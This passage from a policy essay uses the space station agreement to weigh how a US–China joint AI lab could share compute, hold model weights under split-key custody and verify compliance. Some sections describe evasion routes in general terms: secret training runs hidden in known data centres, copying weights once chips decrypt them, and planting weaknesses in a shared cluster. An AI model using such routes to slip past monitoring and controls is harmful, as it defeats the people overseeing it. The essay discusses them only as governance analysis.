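Barter would carry over fairly easily. If B needed more computing time one year, it could offer A electricity for another site in exchange for 40 million chip-hours, which would leave each state with 200 million. As with ESA's barters, each government could spend its money on its own companies. The partners could also trade expert-labelled training data, which Abecassis and colleagues describe as the most expensive kind and the hardest to get.

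Delays would do more damage to a joint AI project than they did to the station, though. ESA's Columbus laboratory was still useful when it arrived five years late, but chips that waited five years for a power connection would have lost most of their value.

Export controls could stop the trade altogether, since the IGA does not require any state to transfer goods or data in breach of its own laws. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) lists chip export controls and China's access to American models among the issues the two countries' AI dialogue still has to address.

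The IGA's rules on technical data would suit the building better than the research. A and B could freely exchange the data they need to connect their equipment, such as voltages, cooling requirements and network standards. A could mark its chip designs as restricted, and B could run the building without them. But people who train a model together have to know how they are training it. The station's data rules also hinder the spread of ideas between American and Chinese researchers, which Goldstein and Salib want because they think both countries gain when the two advance together.

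As a compromise, Brundage suggests that the project keep different training techniques in separate compartments, so that a leak or defection exposes only some of them. He admits that too much separation might make it impossible for outsiders to trust the project. He also suggests that companies could share power and physical security at one site while each keeps its own chips there, which is close to the station's system of separate elements.

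Suppose B withdraws, giving the one year's notice that the IGA requires. B keeps the building and the power supply, and A can remove its chips. Removing them would be a large job, but far easier than taking the station apart. A then needs another site with 150 megawatts of power, and B needs 100,000 chips. If export controls prevent B from buying them, B loses much more from the split than A does, and A can use that as leverage in every negotiation.

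The partners could reduce the imbalance by both accepting the duty that the IGA places on Canada. B would have to keep the site running until A found another, and A would have to leave enough chips and spare parts for B to continue, in return for compensation. A state that expected to need those chips at home would probably refuse.

### What happens to the trained model

The partners could not divide the joint model this way. They can split computing time 60–40, but 60 percent of the model's weights would not work as a smaller model. The IGA is little help, since its patent rule depends on which state registered the module where the work was done and does not settle who owns the result. If A's chips were in B's building, each state could argue that the model was made on its side.

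The simplest answer is to give both states the whole file, as in the table. Goldstein and Salib see this as an advantage, because A loses nothing when B receives a copy. But it weakens the mutual dependence that Roach wants. Once B has the weights, it can leave with the model and needs only chips and power to run it. B's reason to stay would be the prospect of getting the next model. That reason is strong if each new model soon makes the last one obsolete, but weak if progress slows or B can train the successor itself.

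The partners could instead keep the weights in one place and share access to them. Sastry and colleagues suggest that a joint project could license organisations to offer the model to users in their own countries through an online interface, or to adapt it for particular purposes. The partners could meter this access and divide it by percentage, as the station's partners divide crew time. But whoever held the weights could cut the others off, so the others would mostly depend on the holder, whereas the station's partners depend on each other.

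### Safety research without a shared model

A narrower project would avoid this problem by not training a frontier model. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) proposes an AI Safety Project modelled on ITER and CERN. It would have its own substantial compute and engineering staff, and AI companies would agree to give it access to their models. Governments would not have to run it. According to Maas and Villalobos, the project would limit who could see which information, control access to the models and review its work internally before sharing it.

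Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the project might draw safety researchers away from the companies that build frontier models. Maas and Villalobos cite Kaushik and Korda, who doubt that a large government programme could greatly speed up safety research. They argue that the Manhattan Project had a single goal, whereas AI researchers do not agree on what safety means.

Rivals would also have to consider what they might give away. Bucknall and colleagues compared four areas of safety work by asking whether cooperation might advance dangerous capabilities, help the rival more than oneself, expose secrets or create chances for sabotage. They judged that rivals could more easily cooperate on shared protocols, such as common standards for reporting accidents, and on verification, such as checking how much compute a developer used to train a model. Evaluations are harder, because a technique for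 drawing out a model's most dangerous abilities can also help a rival improve its own model.

They also put shared infrastructure in the harder group, because a partner could use a joint computing cluster to develop harmful systems or plant a hidden weakness in it. Yet they compare this cluster to the station, so by their own assessment, the kind of safety project that most resembles the station is one of the harder ones for rivals to share.

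Verification has a Cold War precedent. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which the United States and the Soviet Union tested seismic methods for checking compliance with a 1974 treaty on nuclear tests. The two countries worked together on the measurements while each kept its own weapons.

The station's rules suit joint safety testing. Each country would keep its models and data centres at home, and the two would exchange only what they needed to run a test and read the result. But either side could leave without losing anything it relied on. The project would therefore need some other reason to last, such as a shared fear of accidents or an arms agreement that required both sides to keep checking.

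In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) favours "AI safety in parallel", which he describes as modest and pragmatic. Bucknall and colleagues likewise distinguish parties that pursue a common goal independently from those that do the work together. If Washington and Beijing worked separately on AI safety and compared results, they would need hardly any of the IGA's provisions, since they would have no shared facility to own, supply or leave.

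## Do AI's military and commercial stakes defeat the comparison?

The United States and Russia kept the station going partly because it mattered little to either country's armed forces and no company's profits depended on it. Frontier AI is valuable to armed forces and companies. China has also never taken part in the station, and an AI project would involve software that a departing partner could copy.

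### China and the Wolf Amendment

In October 2007 China's vice minister of science and technology said the country was interested in joining the station. China had put its first astronaut into orbit four years earlier, but it had also destroyed a satellite in a weapons test in early 2007, and it never joined.

In 2011 Congress made the exclusion harder to reverse. Frank Wolf, a Republican who chaired the House subcommittee that funds NASA, objected to a trip NASA's leaders had made to China to explore joint projects. He added to a spending bill a clause barring NASA and the White House science office from paying for bilateral work with China. Congress has kept this clause, the Wolf Amendment, ever since. It forbids NASA "to participate, collaborate, or coordinate bilaterally in any way with China", as quoted in Ropes & Gray's *US House Select Committee Releases Report on NASA's Research Security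 and Enforcement* (2026).

The ban has exceptions. NASA officials may deal with China in multilateral bodies, and the agency can get an exemption for an activity if it certifies that there is no risk of passing on sensitive technology and the FBI agrees. NASA had to get one before American scientists could study lunar samples from a Chinese mission. The amendment does not cover the US military, which warns China about possible collisions in orbit.

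*Should the Wolf Amendment Be Repealed?* (Hart, Cheng and Weeden, 2025) sets out both sides of the argument. Hart, a former space executive, says the amendment neither slowed China's space programme nor improved its human rights record, but did strengthen China's resolve to build its own station. That station, Tiangong, now has a permanent crew. It could be the only crewed station in orbit after about 2030 if no American replacement is ready, according to Space Daily's *China was effectively shut out of the International Space Station* (2026). But China had approved plans for a station in 1992, so its exclusion can't be the only reason Tiangong exists.

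Cheng, an analyst of Chinese security policy, wants to keep the Wolf Amendment. He argues that cooperation in space results from better relations rather than causing them. The Space Review's *Revisiting the Wolf Amendment after 15 years* reports that in a later debate he called the American–Soviet docking of 1975 "a product of détente". The station's history supports him on how partnerships begin, since Russia joined in 1993, when it was short of money and on good terms with Washington. The partnership then survived a collapse in relations, but that is weak evidence that two countries already in conflict could start a partnership.

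The best reply is that politics can change quickly. At the same debate, the political scientist Robert Sutter said that new space cooperation with China would have been impossible a year earlier but now depended on President Trump. But Washington has since tightened its rules on research. In May 2026, a House committee urged NASA to deny funding to universities that repeatedly break the Wolf Amendment. In July, the National Science Foundation replaced case-by-case approval with a ban on projects involving listed Chinese institutions, as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*.

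A proposed White House rule would go further by restricting work with China under grants from every federal agency. According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), it would also cover multilateral projects, which the Wolf Amendment allows. Global Times' *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026), citing the Washington Post, reports that the rule drew nearly half a million public comments. *Proposed OMB rule would upend scientific research, experts say* (McLean, 2026) reports that it was still a proposal in early December.

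### Could partners share custody of the weights?

A partner that left a joint AI project could take a complete copy of the model with it, which isn't possible with a space station. Forethought's 2026 plan for an international project would encrypt the weights and divide them among the founding members to keep a departing partner from taking the model. At least two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights.

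One way to do this is to split the encryption key, which is a long string of zeros and ones. State A receives a random string of the same length. State B receives a string with a 0 wherever the key matches A's string and a 1 wherever it differs. Neither string alone reveals anything about the key, but the two together are enough to rebuild it. A related method works for larger groups. With the nine founders that Forethought suggests, any six could rebuild the key, while five would learn nothing about it.

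If the United States and China were the only members, each could stop the other from unlocking the model. This would resemble the station's exchange of Russian propulsion for American electricity more closely than the plans that give each side its own copy.

The weakness of split custody is that the chips have to decrypt the weights to run the model, and whoever controls the building could try to copy the weights then. Some chips have secure enclaves, sealed areas meant to keep data hidden even from the machine's owner, but both governments would have to trust the chip's designer and believe that the host country could not break in. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) cited a RAND study that found no AI company had good enough security to stop criminal gangs or insiders, let alone a hostile state. Forethought proposes split custody only "if technically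 feasible", and no rival states have yet tried it with a frontier model.

Forethought also wants the leaders of every founding country to have a kill switch for the project's data centres. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* describes similar proposals, in which states hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure, but bases its analysis on the more pessimistic assumption that states hold no such keys. A kill switch could stop a partner from seizing a data centre, but it could not erase a copy of the model weights that had already been taken elsewhere.

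Chips might create a longer-lasting tie. Belfield points out that many steps in making them depend on one to three companies, whereas each of the sensitive goods on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between six and 59 manufacturers. A state that left the project with the model's weights would still need new chips to train the next model. But this dependence is mostly one-sided. As Forethought notes, the United States relies on a Taiwanese chipmaker and a Dutch maker of chip-making machines. Chips would bind China to the project and the United States to its allies, but they would give Washington little reason to fear a Chinese exit. Electricity would not make the United States depend on China either, since it could build power plants at home.

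### Could either side run a better project in secret?

Goldstein and Salib propose keeping their joint lab ahead of every other lab, so that neither country could gain by secretly running its own. The size of the lead depends on how much compute each country contributes. If each contributed half of its compute, as estimated by Abecassis and colleagues, the joint lab would have the equivalent of 655,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The United States would keep the equivalent of 539,500, enough to run a project with more than four-fifths of the joint lab's compute.

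For the lab to have three times as much compute as the United States keeps for itself, each country would have to contribute about 71 percent of its chips. For ten times as much, each would have to contribute 89 percent. That would leave AI companies with little computing power to serve their customers. A secret project might also need less compute than the lab, since it could start from its country's copy of the joint model.

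*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that superintelligence, AI far better than humans at nearly every mental task, would probably take too many resources to develop in secret. Belfield estimated that the largest training run of 2030 might need five gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people. But inspectors who find a data centre still do not know what its chips are doing. A company could secretly train a model in a known data centre, between jobs for ordinary customers.

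Katzke and Futerman call the race a "trust dilemma", in which each state prefers that both hold back but will race if it expects the other to. To illustrate why trust matters so much, suppose that holding back is worth 4 to each state if both do it, racing alone is worth 3, racing each other is worth 2, and holding back alone is worth 0. If the chance that the other state holds back is *p*, holding back is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is better only if *p* is above two-thirds.

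If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, a state would do better to race no matter how much it trusted its rival. Katzke and Futerman think the true value is lower because the leading state might provoke an attack or lose control of its own system. A government that thinks it can win safely will not accept that argument, and inspections alone would not change its mind.

Where governments do prefer mutual restraint, inspections could give them the confidence to choose it. One method Belfield describes is to send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The joint lab's lead in Goldstein and Salib's proposal makes cheating less rewarding, but it cannot replace such checks. Without them, neither government would know how much compute the other had kept back, so neither could tell whether the joint lab was ahead.

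### Military value and relations in late 2026

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for handling AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

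Each government still treats the other's AI industry as a threat. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) describes American accusations of "aggressive, malicious" attempts to extract capabilities from US models. China replied that Washington wanted a monopoly. The United States keeps the most advanced chips from China and reviews licences for some others case by case. In October it ordered civilian agencies to remove products of the Chinese developer DeepSeek from their systems. That month China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

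Business ties are stronger than these measures might suggest. People's Daily Online's *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026), from Chinese state media, reports that Qualcomm and Huawei have agreed to license each other's patents and that American cloud services offer Chinese models. But either side can end these sales and licences without losing anything the two built together.

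Goldstein and Salib argue that AI's military value is the reason to cooperate, because it raises the risk of a pre-emptive attack. Katzke and Futerman also warn of such attacks, but they recommend a verified agreement not to build superintelligence, which would not require the two countries to share a model. Their argument assumes that superintelligence could overcome even a nuclear deterrent. If AI's military benefits arrive more gradually, other states can keep up, and there is less reason either to attack or to accept a joint lab.

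Military value also makes governments less willing to depend on each other. After Crimea, Congress became less willing to rely on Russian engines for military launches. A reader replying to Roach expects the same with China, because American politicians tend to treat their country's growing need for Chinese scientists and supply chains as a security risk. The danger of war may be a good reason for an AI agreement, but the station offers little evidence that this danger would lead governments to build AI together.

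### Private companies and the Intelsat precedent

Governments paid for the station and owned nearly all of it, but private companies own most frontier AI. Anthropic alone had $17 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Those commitments are about twelve times what the United States had spent on the station by 2014, before adjusting for inflation. A joint lab would have to buy out such companies, hire them or force them to take part.

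Intelsat, the international organisation founded in 1964 to run a global satellite network, is a better precedent than the ISS for a project with commercial value. The American telephone company AT&T was planning its own satellite system, and most traffic was between the United States and Europe. The US government feared a monopoly that would neglect developing countries, where it was competing with the Soviet Union for influence. In 1962 Congress set up a private company, COMSAT, to build a network with other countries. Half of COMSAT's shares went to telephone and other communications carriers and half to the public.

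Intelsat's members put in capital, paid to use the satellites and received a return on their investment. Unlike ESA, which owes each member state a fair share of contracts, Intelsat awarded contracts to a member's companies only if their price and quality were competitive.

Each member's share of the vote depended on its expected use. The United States started with 60.1 percent, and its share could never fall below 50.5 percent. On fourteen kinds of important decision, it also needed 12.5 percent from other members. For some of these, including budgets and launches, that requirement fell to 8.5 percent after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 percent, so the European members could delay these decisions but not block them permanently. In practice, most votes were unanimous.

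The first satellite went up in April 1965, and the network covered the world in time for the 1969 moon landing. A new agreement in 1973 capped the American vote at 40 percent and began moving management away from COMSAT. Forethought takes this as proof that countries can jointly build a technology with large commercial and strategic value. But the American government had more control over satellites than it has over AI. It had paid for much of the early research, and no American company could reach orbit without government rockets.

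Intelsat was not a partnership between rivals either. Washington kept the negotiations out of the United Nations partly because it feared the Soviet Union would delay them. Moscow launched a competing network, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it stayed small. Forethought's AI version would also start without the main rival. It would give the United States 52 percent of the vote, and its nine founding countries would not include China. China could join later, but it would have to accept American control of most decisions. Beijing has much less reason to accept that than European governments had in 1964, because the best Chinese models are only months behind, whereas the Europeans could not build a rival system.

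### Can diplomacy keep up with AI?

Almost fifteen years passed between Reagan's invitation in January 1984 and the launch of the first station module in November 1998. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* estimates that the United States leads China in AI by about seven months. Developers plan to build a gigawatt-scale data centre in as little as twelve months and have completed one frontier facility in about four.

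A large international project can move faster than the station did. The station's partners redesigned it repeatedly and renegotiated the treaty to admit Russia, and the first module flew less than five years after Russia's formal invitation. Intelsat went from an American law to a signed agreement in two years by starting with a few allies and putting off the hardest questions. Its members signed temporary terms and promised to negotiate permanent ones later.

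Rivals could copy Intelsat's temporary agreement, but they would find it harder to copy the rest of its approach. Intelsat's talks moved quickly partly because Europe had little bargaining power, and Forethought concedes that more equal partners may hold out for better terms. Even two years of talks would be more than three times as long as the current American lead, so the balance of power could shift before anyone signed.

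The notice period for withdrawal would also have to be shorter. The IGA requires a year's notice, which is enough time for a departing partner to build a frontier data centre. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* recommends four months for a treaty that limits AI training, based on how long the remaining members would need to stay ahead of a newcomer building such a data centre. Shorter notice suits such a treaty better than a shared lab, because the lab's remaining partner might have only four months to replace any chips or site it lost.

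### Could the joint project itself be dangerous?

*Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that international control would not help because nobody knows how to build superhuman AI safely. It points out that a group of alchemists can't turn lead into gold any better than one can. It also predicts that the managers of an international AI institute would see approving research as their job, even if their mandate allowed them to stop it.

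The page's example from spaceflight is the Shuttle Challenger, which broke up after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. NASA had already delayed the launch three times, and another delay would have been awkward. According to the page, the operators at Chernobyl felt similar pressure to finish a safety test that had failed to go ahead three times. The page predicts that an AI institute would give in to the same pressure after a few failed safety tests.

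Two disasters are too few to show that people will delay only so many times, and the Shuttle flight just before Challenger launched safely after a longer run of delays. But there was real schedule pressure, and sharing a project among governments would not remove it. The station's partners urgently wanted modules in orbit, and an AI lab's sponsors would want results at least as badly.

Forethought replies that if the members of a single project banned frontier training everywhere else, they could pause for a few months without a competitor overtaking them. *If Anyone Builds It* agrees that a joint institute would need such a ban, but argues that the institute would use the time to build something lethal. Pausing would be harder for Goldstein and Salib's lab, because its purpose is to stay ahead of every other lab. If rivals were seven months behind and still working, a pause of more than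 seven months would end the lead that keeps its two sponsors from racing.

Even a lab that kept its AI under control could give too much power to whoever ran it. Katzke and Futerman warn that a system strong enough to defeat another great power would also give its controllers enormous power at home. Forethought thinks an international project would restrain any single country better than a purely American one, but would concentrate power more than regulated private companies do. Under its plan, releasing model weights or changing the goals the AI is trained to follow would require both a two-thirds vote and the consent of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States, with 52 percent of the vote, could not make those decisions alone.

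In a lab run only by the United States and China, a similar rule would let each government block the other but give other countries no say. Forethought's proposal would reserve 10 percent of the project's shares for countries that agree not to train frontier models. The shares would bring those countries income but would not let them stop the two largest powers from using the AI against them.
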